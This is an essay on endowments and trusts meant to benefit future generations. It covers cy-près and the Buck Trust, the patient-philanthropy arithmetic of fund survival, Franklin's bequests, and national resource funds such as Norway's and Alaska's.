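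The Buck Trust shows how little room this can leave. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left her oil shares for the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, a very rich area north of San Francisco. The estate valued the shares at about $170 each. In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share, which brought the trust about $253 million. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) gives a detailed account of what followed.

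The San Francisco Foundation, which served five counties, decided where the money went. Its rules let it change a donor's purpose without going to court, but only by unanimous vote. In January 1984 four members of its committee voted to spend some of the money outside Marin, two voted against and one abstained. The foundation then asked a court to apply cy-près. It argued that spending everything in Marin was impracticable and inefficient because the fund had become so large and Marin was so rich compared with its neighbors, though it did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs.

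At the trial in 1986, the judge excluded evidence about needs in the other counties. To prove inefficiency, the foundation called witnesses to criticize its own grants in Marin, which infuriated the recipients. California's attorney general also opposed the change. After nearly six months the foundation gave up and resigned, and the judge ruled that cy-près did not apply. He found that Buck wanted the money to stay in Marin however much it was worth. Some evidence supported this, since she and her husband had always thought the shares were worth far more than their market price. The trust paid more than $12 million in lawyers' fees.

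The judge was probably right on a narrow reading of the law. The trustees could still spend the money in Marin, and a rule that let trustees move a gift whenever they found a better use would make every donor's instructions optional. But the case is a warning for anyone who gives AI shares, because the shares might also rise twentyfold in value and a court might still enforce terms that suited a much smaller fund.

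### Rule by the dead

Thomas Jefferson would have objected to both Holdeen's plan and Buck's. In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), he argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its fruits but don't own it outright. Using a French mortality table, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. By then, most of the people who could have agreed to a law or a public debt would be gone. He concluded that every law and constitution naturally expires after 19 years, and he applied the principle to perpetual gifts to churches, hospitals and colleges. On this view, a trust created in 2026 would lose its authority in 2045.

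Jefferson rejected the objection that the living can always repeal a law they dislike, because he thought factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from getting its way. A private trust is harder still for the public to change, since citizens normally have no vote on its terms.

In *The Principles of Political Economy*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill accepted gifts for public purposes but opposed letting donors fix the details forever. If someone founds a school and dictates what it must teach, nobody can know whether those doctrines will be worth teaching centuries later. Mill wanted the law to enforce such instructions only if a suitable authority could revise them after a certain interval. In 1869 The Spectator reported his view that the law should protect even eccentric endowments for a set period, and suggested that thirty to forty years would be enough.

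The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) made a proposal similar to Mill's. It suggested letting a court change a private trust after a material change of circumstances, once an initial period of immunity had passed.

*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Madison's reply to Jefferson that the living have a natural claim only to the earth in its natural state. He argued that they owe the dead a debt for improving it, and can settle that debt only by carrying out the wishes of the dead. The argument seems to fit AI shares well, because an AI company is almost entirely something that people built, but it would give whoever built or bought an asset a say over it forever. It also overlooks the millions of people whose writing AI models learned from, and whose wishes a shareholder's deed would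 not carry out.

Jefferson's own letter contains a better reply. He wanted France to declare in its constitution that the nation could not borrow more than it could repay within 19 years. Such a rule restrains the living, including those who make it, to protect people not yet born. Monticello's *Generational Debt*, from the museum at Jefferson's home, draws the same implication, that each generation may take no more from the earth than its fair share for one lifetime. A trust that stops people in 2040 from spending shares meant for 2126 protects later generations in a similar way.

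However, a limit on debt leaves later generations free to decide what to do with what they inherit, while a deed that tells people in 2126 how to spend their money restricts that freedom. Jefferson's objection is therefore much stronger against detailed instructions than against saving as such. The objection to saving still has some force for people in 2070, who may face an emergency the founder did not foresee while trustees hold the money for later generations. Mill's revising authority would help them, but it would also give them a way to take money meant for others.

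### Could "future generations" be a valid beneficiary?

A private trust for everyone alive in 2126 could last long enough under South Dakota law, or under English law if it ended by 2151. The class of beneficiaries would be an obstacle, though, because a court needs to know to whom the trustee owes duties. Hardly any members of the class could be identified before 2126, and there might then be ten billion of them. An $83 billion fund divided equally among ten billion people would give each about $8.

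A charitable trust looks more promising because it needs a purpose, not a list of people. But "future generations" identifies only who should benefit, not how, so it could cover cash payments to people who are already rich, which a court might well refuse to call charitable. Relieving poverty, advancing education or protecting people from disasters would be safer purposes, and the deed could direct them toward people living in 2126 and later. The founder could also leave the fund to a government. The Second Circuit held in Holdeen's case that a trust for a state is charitable even if the donor does not say how the state should use the money.

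Even if the trust's purpose is valid, the trustees might be unable to keep the shares. Federal law required the Buck Trust to distribute at least 5 percent of its assets each year, according to Quimbee's *In re Estate of Buck*. Under the same rule, an $83 billion fund would have to distribute more than $4 billion a year. If the shares paid no dividends, the trustees would have to sell some or give them away, along with any votes attached to them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids this problem because it is a purpose trust whose shares carry votes but no economic rights.

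The founder would also have to plan for a rich future. If the deed helps only the needy of 2126 and nobody is needy by then, its purpose becomes impossible and a court can apply cy-près. If it helps the people of California, whatever their income, the Buck decision suggests the money might have to stay there even if every Californian were a millionaire and people elsewhere were poor. The deed should therefore give someone the power to change who benefits, and say when they may use it.

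Holdeen's fallback clause is worth copying because it preserved his trusts when his plan for saving failed. But it gave the Unitarians a financial reason to want that plan to fail. A founder who names a living charity as the fallback should also name and pay someone to defend the saving plan in court.

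## What happens to money left to grow for centuries

Holdeen's plan failed in court before anyone could learn whether his money would have grown as he expected. Even a founder whose saving plan is lawful needs a good reason to delay spending and a fund that lasts through the delay.

Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money to spend later, possibly centuries later, in the hope that it will do more good then. The economist Philip Trammell developed the main argument for it. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) concluded that, on standard assumptions, patient funders should invest most of their money in most circumstances.

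### Why a patient funder might wait

In a podcast interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), Trammell argued that patient funders can do more good by investing their money and giving it away later, because interest rates partly reflect other people's impatience. As people get richer, it costs more to improve their lives by a given amount. Suppose this cost rises by 4 percent a year. Investors who cared equally about this year and next would accept a 4 percent return for waiting. But most people are impatient and care less about their descendants than about themselves, so they might demand 6 percent. A funder who cares equally about both years can earn the 6 percent and do about 2 percent more good by waiting a year. Trammell added that this gain compounds for as long as the impatience lasts.

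In the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg, the market return r includes δ, the impatience of ordinary investors. A funder whose own δ is zero needs a return of only ηg to break even, where g is the growth rate of consumption and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Faster growth normally raises the return too, which partly answers the worry that growth will make saved money useless.

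Land prices show the same effect. Trammell says a hundred-year lease costs about 90 percent as much as owning the land outright. Someone who buys land and sells such a lease therefore gets the land from year 100 onward for about a tenth of its price.

In Trammell's most surprising example, a fund earns 4.4 percent a year for 279 years and grows about 165,000-fold, while investors in rich countries become about 250 times richer. With η = 1, giving the fund to those investors would do about 660 times as much good as giving the original sum to a typical investor today. Trammell calculates that it would even do slightly more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. He uses the example only to show the least that waiting could achieve, and doesn't recommend such a gift. The example assumes that extra money never stops helping the rich and that the worst off have no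 special priority. Many people would reject the second assumption, and therefore the conclusion.

A fund that waits can also use what people learn in the meantime, and can save its money for a time when spending it would make an unusually large difference. Trammell did not think the COVID-19 pandemic was such a time, because most of its damage would come within a few years and governments were already willing to pay. He thought patient funders should look for crises with unusually long-lasting effects. The development of AI could be one, in which case his reasoning would favor spending a good deal now.

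### When other funders are less patient

Most causes have several funders. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, models two who pay for the same public good. Each has a fixed budget and earns a return r without risk, and they differ only in how heavily they discount the future. If either were the only funder, the best plan would be to spend a constant fraction α of the remaining money each year:

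α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here δ is the funder's own rate of pure time preference, and γ measures how quickly extra spending on the cause loses value. With r = 5 percent and γ = 2, a perfectly patient funder (δ = 0) who acts alone should still spend 2.5 percent of its money each year.

In the simplest equilibrium with two funders, the impatient funder spends everything first, and the patient one spends nothing until that money is gone. With γ = 1, discount rates of 4 percent and 1 percent, and a tenth of the total money held by the patient funder, the paper's formulas imply that the patient funder starts spending after about 72 years. If the patient funder holds only a hundredth, it starts after about 131 years.

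Trammell also proves that many other equilibria exist, including some that both funders prefer, so the long wait is not a firm prediction. The model leaves out wars, theft and bad trustees.

It does show that minimum payouts, such as the 5 percent a year that US law requires of foundations, can badly hurt a patient funder by forcing it to spend faster than it wants. As the patient funder's share of the money shrinks toward zero, the funder would give up almost its whole budget to escape such a minimum. This is because early grants add little to what the impatient funder is already spending, and they use up money that would be scarce later.

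Galle (2016), in *Pay It Forward?*, argues that American foundations and similar bodies spend too slowly. They held about $1 trillion in investments but spent only a tiny fraction of it each year while urgent needs went unmet. Galle mainly blames the terms on which donors give, and says the law has encouraged the buildup.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a fund earns a return r each year and has a yearly chance h of losing everything. After T years, the expected value of one dollar is:

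[(1 + r)(1 − h)]^T

The table uses a return of 5 percent after inflation over 200 years.

| Yearly chance of total loss | Chance of lasting 200 years | Expected value of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | About $17,300 |
| 0.5% | About 37% | About $6,300 |
| 2% | About 1.8% | About $300 |
| 5% | About 1 in 28,500 | About $0.60 |

At a 2 percent annual chance of loss, half the funds fail within about 34 years, and about 18 of every 1,000 survive for 200 years. Each survivor has $17,300 for every dollar it started with, and the other 982 have nothing. No fund holds the average of $300. In a forum discussion, *The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell accepted that a policy could have the highest expected value and still probably never pay out.

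A founder can reasonably judge a fund by its average outcome if thousands of independent funds serve the people of 2126. But if there is only one fund, those people will most likely get nothing from it. Splitting the money among separate funds in different countries makes the total more predictable, as long as the funds don't all fail together, but it does not raise the average.

Averaging uncertain risks before compounding them also understates the expected value. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.5 percent or 5 percent. Compounding with the average, 2.75 percent, gives about $65 after 200 years. Compounding with each risk separately and then averaging the results gives the correct expected value, about $3,200, almost all of which comes from the case in which the risk is low. Someone who thinks long survival is unlikely can therefore still find the expected value of waiting very high.

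### Franklin's two cities

In a 1789 addition to his will, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for 200 years. The cities were to lend the money at 5 percent interest to young married craftsmen, who would repay a tenth of the loan each year. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after 100 years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century, which he calculated would turn it into £4,061,000.

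Franklin's final figure was about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. When the 200 years ended, Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million. Prices had also risen so much that both sums bought far less than he would have imagined.

Much of the gap comes from a return slightly lower than Franklin assumed. Boston's fund had about $390,000 after the first century, which works out to average growth of about 4.6 percent a year. That was 0.4 percentage points below his assumed rate, and it left the fund a third short of his forecast for that century.

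Philadelphia had less than half as much as Boston by then. Factories were replacing apprenticeships, so both cities had trouble finding suitable borrowers. Boston's managers moved much of their money into an account with a life insurance company, where it earned steady interest. Philadelphia kept lending for longer and lost money when borrowers failed to repay.

Both of Franklin's funds survived a civil war and two world wars, but by the end neither was still lending mainly to young craftsmen. Philadelphia had turned to home mortgages, and Boston's money went to a technical school. This was a mild and probably sensible form of value drift. The two successes are also weak evidence that other funds would last, since Franklin was famous and his cities had unusually stable governments.

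### Endowments that were meant to last forever

Islamic endowments, called waqfs, provide a much larger sample. The founder of a waqf permanently gives up property to support something like a mosque, school or hospital, and the law generally forbids the waqf's managers from selling it. Muslims founded many thousands of waqfs to last forever, but few old ones survive with their endowments intact.

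Governments took many Islamic endowments, known as waqfs. In 1826 the Ottoman sultan Mahmud II created a ministry that took control of endowment income, and Egypt abolished family waqfs in 1952. In England, Henry VIII closed the monasteries and seized their land in the 1530s. Rigid deeds also damaged waqfs, because managers had to follow instructions that no longer made sense.

However, a single event can destroy thousands of endowments, so their failures are not independent evidence. Suppose a conquest or revolution that destroys every endowment in a region has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year. Any one endowment then has about a 0.7 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. The chance that at least one of a million endowments in that region survives is no higher, because one such event destroys them all. The loss of so many waqfs is compatible with a fairly low yearly risk, but it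 shows that creating more funds under one government offers little protection.

A fund can also keep its independence and still perform badly. Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron who died in 1919, left most of his fortune locked up until 21 years after the death of his last surviving grandchild. The fortune was worth roughly $400 million in 2011 dollars when he died, but his heirs divided about $100 million in 2011. It had lost about three quarters of its value over a period when the American economy grew enormously.

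The simple formula assumes that the risk of loss stays constant as a fund grows, which is doubtful because a larger fund is a more tempting target for rulers and thieves. At 5 percent a year, the founder's $83 billion would become about $1.4 quadrillion in 200 years. Even if the world economy grew by 2 percent a year, the fund would then equal about a quarter of a year's world output. If the yearly risk were 0.5 percent for the first century and 5 percent for the second, the expected value of a dollar after 200 years would fall from $6,300 to about $62.

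### Estimates of expropriation and value drift

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay from about 2020, collects preliminary guesses for these risks. It estimates the risk of expropriation at up to 0.05 percent a year. Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China had nationwide expropriations between 1900 and 2018, and both were relatively poor and unstable at the time. This suggests that a founder can reduce the risk by choosing countries carefully. But the figure covers nationwide seizures, and a government might take one very large fund while leaving everyone else's savings alone.

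The essay puts value drift in institutions at 0.5 percent a year. This estimate rests partly on a figure from Trammell, which combined drift with expropriation and came from what he called a "cursory look" at institutions from the past thousand years that were explicitly trying to last. A separate estimate that nations cease to exist at about 0.5 percent a year weakly supports it. The true rate could easily be higher, because successful old institutions leave better records than those that failed early. If 99 of every 100 ordinary organizations disappear within a century, their yearly failure rate is about 4.5 percent. At a 5 percent return, the expected value of a dollar would then grow to only about $1.70 in 200 years.

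The essay suggests value drift of about 10 percent a year for individual donors. In one poll of a single person's contacts, only 45 percent were still committed to altruism after five years. A binding trust may therefore be much safer than a founder's promise to give later.

The essay also estimates a 0.001 to 3 percent chance each year that superintelligent AI makes money useless, either because everyone dies or because nobody needs anything more. At 3 percent, this risk alone would leave a fund about a 5 percent chance of lasting a century.

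### The dispute in 2025

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to waiting because poor people could invest the money themselves. If a donor invested $10 billion at 7 percent a year, it would grow to $8.68 trillion in a century. Poor people who received the $10 billion now could invest it and end up with the same amount. If they would rather spend it on food or medicine, that is probably because spending it helps them more.

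Trammell replied in the comments that people are less patient than would be best for them and their descendants. A donor who cares about all of them equally should therefore wait longer to give than the present recipients would like. The argument holds only if the donor may overrule people about their own families' money. That condition is easier to accept for a fund meant for strangers in 2126, who have no say in what today's recipients spend.

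Bouchard also objects that saving a life may become much more expensive. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives now. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million in 2126. The $8.68 trillion would then save only about 1.2 million lives. Bouchard notes that this result depends heavily on how fast poor countries grow.

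The result also depends on how long the fund waits. If it waits 150 years and the cost of saving a life rises by 2 percent a year after the first century, the fund would have about $256 trillion and could save about 12.7 million lives, provided it could still find that many to save. With a 1 percent yearly chance of losing everything, the expected number falls to about 2.8 million, still more than giving now would save. With a 2 percent chance, it falls to about 600,000. Nobody knows the risk of loss accurately enough to choose between these estimates.

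Trammell pointed out that his argument does not favor 100 years in particular and allows for a significant risk of expropriation. He claims only that, until patient funders control a large share of the money for the cause, there is probably some later time when giving would do more good than giving now. Bouchard thinks that governments would almost certainly outlaw patient foundations if they grew as large as the arithmetic implies. That prediction is plausible, since lawmakers limited saving after Thellusson's much smaller scheme.

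### Capital in the 22nd century

Full automation would change both the returns on saving and the political risk. Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless taxes or shocks such as wars prevent it. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

They reason that capital has so far needed workers, which limited what its owners could gain by accumulating more. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports that view of the past, at least for the United States. Owners of capital have historically received 20 to 40 percent of income in rich countries. Under full automation, their share would rise toward 100 percent.

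Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is about 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for stocks. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

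Inequality could keep growing after that, because some owners save more than others and large investors often earn higher returns. Large investors can buy into private companies that are closed to small savers, and private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. An $83 billion fund would have the advantages of a large investor.

New fortunes have also limited old ones' share of wealth, as entrepreneurs overtook heirs. If AI systems do the inventing, their owners get the new fortunes too. The main remaining threat to an old fortune is its owner's spending. Trammell and Patel therefore expect a growing share of income to go to family trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and to charitable trusts and foundations that commit to spending slowly. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year. The assets of a trust that pays out 5 percent each year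 grow by 14 percent, while those of a family that spends 10 percent grow by 8 percent. If the two start with equal wealth, the trust has about 15 times as much as the family after 50 years.

This is also why they think the 5 percent payout minimum would become "close to meaningless" unless lawmakers raise it. A foundation that earns 5 percent and pays out 5 percent shrinks very slightly, but one that earns 30 percent grows by more than 23 percent after the same payout.

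But the minimum could still reduce a foundation's share of the world's wealth. In an economy where all income comes from capital, growth depends on how much of that income owners reinvest. If owners earn 30 percent a year on their wealth and spend a tenth of that income, total wealth grows by 27 percent a year. A foundation growing at 23.5 percent would then hold a shrinking share. Its share grows only if other owners, on average, spend more than 5 percent of their wealth each year.

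A fund's share of total wealth also depends on its risk of loss. To keep its share before any payouts, a fund needs (1 + r)(1 − h) to be at least 1 + g, where r is its yearly return, h is its yearly risk of loss, and g is the growth of total wealth. If the return is 5 percent and growth is 2 percent, the risk can be at most about 2.9 percent a year. If the return is 30 percent and growth is 27 percent, the limit falls to about 2.3 percent. Very high returns would make the surviving funds rich, but they would not make a fund's share any safer if total wealth were also growing this fast.

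To increase its share of total wealth, a fund must also take the right amount of investment risk. Suppose a yearly bet either triples the stake or loses it, with equal odds. Staking everything each year gives the highest expected wealth, but only 1 in 1,024 investors still has any money after ten years. Investors who follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, would stake a quarter of their wealth each year, and their typical wealth would grow by about 6 percent a year. Under simplifying assumptions, investors who follow something close to this rule eventually own almost everything, provided others don't save more or have access to better investments.

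Trammell and Patel do not present this as a good outcome. To limit inequality, they recommend a steep, progressive and preferably global tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. They also suggest extending minimum spending rules to individuals. These measures would severely limit a fund for 2126 unless lawmakers exempted it, and every rich family would have reason to ask for the same exemption.

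### Whether ownership would survive

Much of the criticism concerns the assumption that people will still own the capital. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), doubts that today's property rights would survive AI that can do all work. He also expects people to keep wanting things from other people, which would create new jobs. Trammell and Patel accept that some people may still work, possibly for high wages. Their argument requires only that machines offer a close enough substitute for each human product that buyers don't shift most of their spending to the human version.

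The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects more strongly in *Dos Capital* (2026), finding it implausible that humans would stay in control of extremely capable AI and keep collecting the income from what they own. He thinks losing control would be a much bigger problem than inequality.

The commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay who expects AIs to end up owning the capital doubts that even a broad index fund would protect human investors, or that people would keep control of governments. Governments now depend on human officials to run them and human soldiers and police to defend them, and citizens can vote or revolt. The commenter expects most of these checks to weaken at about the same time as workers lose their economic value.

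Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive because people may keep the power to cause destruction even when nobody needs their work. They give biological weapons as an example of how that power could spread. The commenter replies that such weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. Such a state would also have good reason to treat a large, free population as a danger. The reply is convincing. Even if it were wrong, a fund whose safety depends on millions of people being able to threaten mass death would serve future generations badly.

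Even with a large risk of losing everything during the transition to full automation, the arithmetic would still favor waiting. A single 50 percent chance of total loss halves a fund's expected value, whereas a 5 percent chance every year for two centuries wipes out nearly all of it. But money held until after the transition cannot affect whether ownership, or any human say in government, survives it. A founder who thinks Thompson or Mowshowitz is right should spend at least part of the fund before the transition is over.

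## National funds that save resource income for later generations

Governments have also set money aside for people not yet born, on a far larger scale than Franklin or Holdeen did. Norway's oil fund alone holds about $2.3 trillion, or roughly $410,000 for every Norwegian. A government doesn't need a court's permission to save, but later governments can usually spend the money.

A savings fund turns temporary income, usually from oil, gas or minerals, into lasting financial wealth. Other state funds have different purposes. A stabilization fund, such as Alaska's Constitutional Budget Reserve, holds money for years when revenue falls. A pension reserve, such as Australia's Future Fund, holds money for pensions promised to particular people. A state investment company, such as Singapore's Temasek, owns businesses to make a profit or develop the economy.

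The names of these funds can be misleading. Norway's is officially the Government Pension Fund Global, but no Norwegian has a personal claim on it. The pension rights that Norwegians have already earned from the state come to about 11.5 trillion kroner, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*. That is more than half the fund's value, so living people could use up much of the fund without any change in its stated purpose.

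### Turning oil into other capital

A country that sells its oil and spends the proceeds is running down its wealth. In 1977 the Canadian economist John Hartwick worked out how to avoid this. Under the Hartwick rule, a country invests all the rent from a finite resource, meaning the income from sales above the cost of extraction, in capital that people can reproduce, such as machines and buildings:

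investment = (price − cost of extracting one more barrel) × barrels sold

In Hartwick's model, a country that invests all its oil profits in new capital can consume the same amount every year forever, because the capital gradually replaces the oil in production.

Suppose oil brings a government $100 billion a year after costs, for 20 years, and the government can invest abroad at 3 percent after inflation. The table compares three policies, in billions of dollars.

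| Policy | Spending in year 1 | Spending in year 20 | Yearly spending after the oil is gone | Fund when the oil runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Save all the oil income and spend only the returns | 0 | 57 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Keep total wealth constant | 44.6 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 1,488 |

At the start, the right to 20 years of oil income is worth $1,488 billion. A year later it is worth $55.4 billion less, so a government that wants to keep its total wealth constant saves $55.4 billion and spends the rest of that year's oil income. Saving all the oil income would make later generations better off than the first one. Hartwick's model requires saving all of it because the model describes a closed economy, in which the return on capital falls as capital accumulates.

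The rule works only if capital can replace the resource. It also doesn't specify where to invest, and a poor country may get a better return from schools and power lines at home than from foreign shares. Finally, the rule is only a way to avoid leaving later people worse off. If they will be much richer for other reasons, the doubts about saving for rich people apply to oil money too.

Five funds have tried to do something like this, with very different rules.

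| Fund and starting date | Money in | Money out | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, first deposit 1996 | All the state's net petroleum income | About 3% of the fund a year, on average | A statute for deposits, a political guideline for spending |
| Alaska, 1976 | At least 25% of certain mineral revenues | Earnings only; by statute, 5% of average value a year | The constitution for the principal, ordinary law for the rest |
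| Kuwait, 1976 | At least 10% of state revenue until 2020 | Nothing without a new law | Ordinary law |
| Alberta, 1976 | At first, 30% of nonrenewable resource revenue | Since 1982, most investment income | Ordinary law |
| Nauru, 1968 | Part of the royalties on phosphate | No effective limit | Ordinary law |

### Norway's guideline

Norway's policy resembles the second row of the example. The state puts all its net petroleum income into the fund, then withdraws enough each year to cover the deficit in the rest of its budget. Over time, it is supposed to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. The government estimated this return at 4 percent in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in the 2018 budget. The ministry estimates that if the government spends 2.7 percent in normal years, its spending will average 3 percent over time, because governments spend more in recessions.

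Governments have recently kept to this. Spending has been between 2.6 and 2.8 percent of the fund since 2024. Solsvik and Wagner (2026) report in *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen* that the 2027 budget proposal would withdraw 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7 percent.

Norway has paid about 5.6 trillion kroner into its national fund since 1996, net of withdrawals, and the investments have earned another 15.2 trillion, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026). The return since 1998 has averaged 4.5 percent a year after inflation and costs. At that rate, the fund would keep growing even if Norway sold no more oil.

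These returns have made the guideline easy to follow. Spending has stayed near the same percentage of the fund, but the amount spent will have risen by almost half between 2024 and 2027 if parliament passes the budget. Withdrawals now pay for about 27 percent of the central government's budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026). If the fund lost 40 percent of its value, the same amount of spending would be 4.5 percent of the fund instead of 2.7 percent. The guideline lets the government adjust over several years, so a long slump would test whether voters accept cuts to protect later generations.

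### The suspension of Norway's ethical rules

Norway's ethical rules have proved weaker than its spending guideline. An independent Council on Ethics used to recommend that the fund sell companies involved in serious wrongdoing, and the central bank's board usually agreed. In the summer of 2025 the fund sold its shares in several Israeli companies and in Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel used in Gaza and the West Bank. The Trump administration protested.

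Weeks later, parliament voted to pause such sales and review the rules. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reports that the government denied it was worried about upsetting the United States, where the fund holds more than half its assets. IPE, a trade publication for pension investors, says one reason for the vote was that the old rules might have forced the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings.

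In October 2026 a government commission proposed taking away the council's right to recommend exclusions. The commission also favored letting the fund invest in makers of nuclear weapons from certain allied countries. The council's head threatened to resign if this happens, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). The government plans to make its own proposals in spring 2027.

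The dispute bears on AI because technology companies make up 32 percent of the fund's shares, a stake of about 5.3 trillion kroner, or $560 billion. Its largest holdings include Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Interfax's *Суверенный фонд Норвегии в III квартале получил отрицательную доходность* (2026). Selling shares in such companies on principle could cost later Norwegians a lot of money.

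Keeping the shares gives the fund only modest influence, since it owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Its managers voted on nearly 76,000 resolutions in the first half of 2026, but their *Half-year results 2026* (2026) warns that shareholders are losing voting rights around the world.

### Alaska's constitution and its dividend

In 1976 two thirds of Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment that created the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state must save at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues in the fund's principal, which it may invest but not spend. Changing these rules would take a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature and then a statewide vote.

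The Alaska Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). About $73.8 billion of this was principal, including gains on investments the fund had not yet sold. The other $18.1 billion was in an earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend with a simple majority vote.

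A statute sets the yearly withdrawal at 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years, but this limit does not bind the legislature. The legislature's chief counsel, Wallace, advised that lawmakers can take any amount from the reserve each year for any public purpose.

The constitution also does not protect the principal against inflation. The legislature can offset inflation by moving money from the reserve into the principal, but it moved nothing in the 2026 fiscal year, when the corporation estimated that $1.5 billion was needed. The money stayed in the reserve, where a later legislature can spend it.

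Most of the disputes are over the Permanent Fund dividend, a yearly payment to every eligible resident. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for it, and a state senator and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution generally forbids lawmakers to commit revenue to a purpose in advance, but the 1976 amendment allows automatic deposits into the fund. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017), the senator argued that this exception also made the dividend automatic. The Alaska Supreme Court (2017) rejected the argument, so lawmakers decide the amount each year and the governor can veto it.

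In 2026 the old formula would have paid about $3,800 a person. That would have cost $2.4 billion and taken nearly half of the Constitutional Budget Reserve, according to KTOO's *House committee OKs $3,800 dividend that would spend half of state savings* (2026). Supporters cited the cost of food and heating. The co-chair of the Senate finance committee replied that the state's schools were "literally falling apart", as KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reports. The legislature settled on $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs.

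Walker, who is running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 to each recipient (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). At the current number of recipients, this would cost about $6 billion.

Defenders of the dividend often say it protects the fund, because voters guard something that pays them. That is probably true of the principal, but the dividend also gives voters a reason to demand larger payments now. Both sides of the 2026 dispute wanted the money for Alaskans already alive, though new school buildings would also serve some children born later.

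The corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) reports that $51.4 billion of the fund's earnings has gone to current generations since the fund began, and $63.1 billion is for future ones. The second figure overstates the amount reserved for future generations because it includes undistributed income that the legislature could spend next year.

### Kuwait's savings in war and deficit

Kuwait started its Future Generations Fund in 1976 with half the money in its main reserve. From then on, the government had to add at least 10 percent of state revenue to the fund each year, whether or not the budget was in surplus.

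When Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait's investment office in London acted as finance ministry for the government in exile, according to the Kuwait Investment Authority's *About KIA*. Iraq would have controlled any savings invested at home. The government drew on the fund during the war, which was reasonable because later generations also needed the country to survive.

Lower oil prices did more damage to the fund's rules. By July 2020 the main reserve was running out, and the rating agency S&P (2020) listed suspending the 10 percent transfer among the government's likely next steps. In August, 44 years after the rule began, the National Assembly made the transfers conditional on a budget surplus (Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, *Kuwait's National Assembly approves law making transfers of state revenue*, 2020).

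The government then asked parliament for permission to withdraw up to $16.5 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Kuwait Is Said to Plan Drawdown From Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The plan stalled, but in 2024 the emir suspended parliament for up to four years, so he can now change the fund's rules by decree.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much is left in the fund. Kuwaiti law forbids officials to disclose information about the authority's work, and the state does not publish the fund's balance. Bloomberg put the fund at $600 billion at the time of the withdrawal request.

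### Nauru and Alberta

Nauru is a Pacific island of about 10,000 people whose economy once depended on phosphate, a raw material for fertilizer. The government put part of the royalties into a trust for when the phosphate ran out, and by about 1990 the trust held more than A$1 billion by most estimates. But Nauru spent far more than it earned and borrowed against the trust's assets. It put money into hotels, an airline and a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. In 2004 lenders took control of its main properties, including an office tower in Melbourne.

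Nauru had saved enough to support its people for a long time, but it had no limit on withdrawals that also covered borrowing against the fund. A government that can pledge a fund as security for loans can spend it without formally withdrawing anything. Mining had also stripped most of the island's interior, which even a well-run fund could not have replaced. Nauru has since set up a new trust fund, which it controls jointly with the foreign donors who contribute to it.

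Alberta, an oil-rich Canadian province, abandoned its rule on deposits. From 1976, its Heritage Savings Trust Fund received 30 percent of the province's income from oil, gas and other nonrenewable resources. The government halved that share in the early 1980s and stopped regular deposits in 1987, after oil prices collapsed. From 1982 it also moved the fund's investment income into the provincial budget. The fund's dollar value then barely changed for about 15 years, while inflation reduced its real value.

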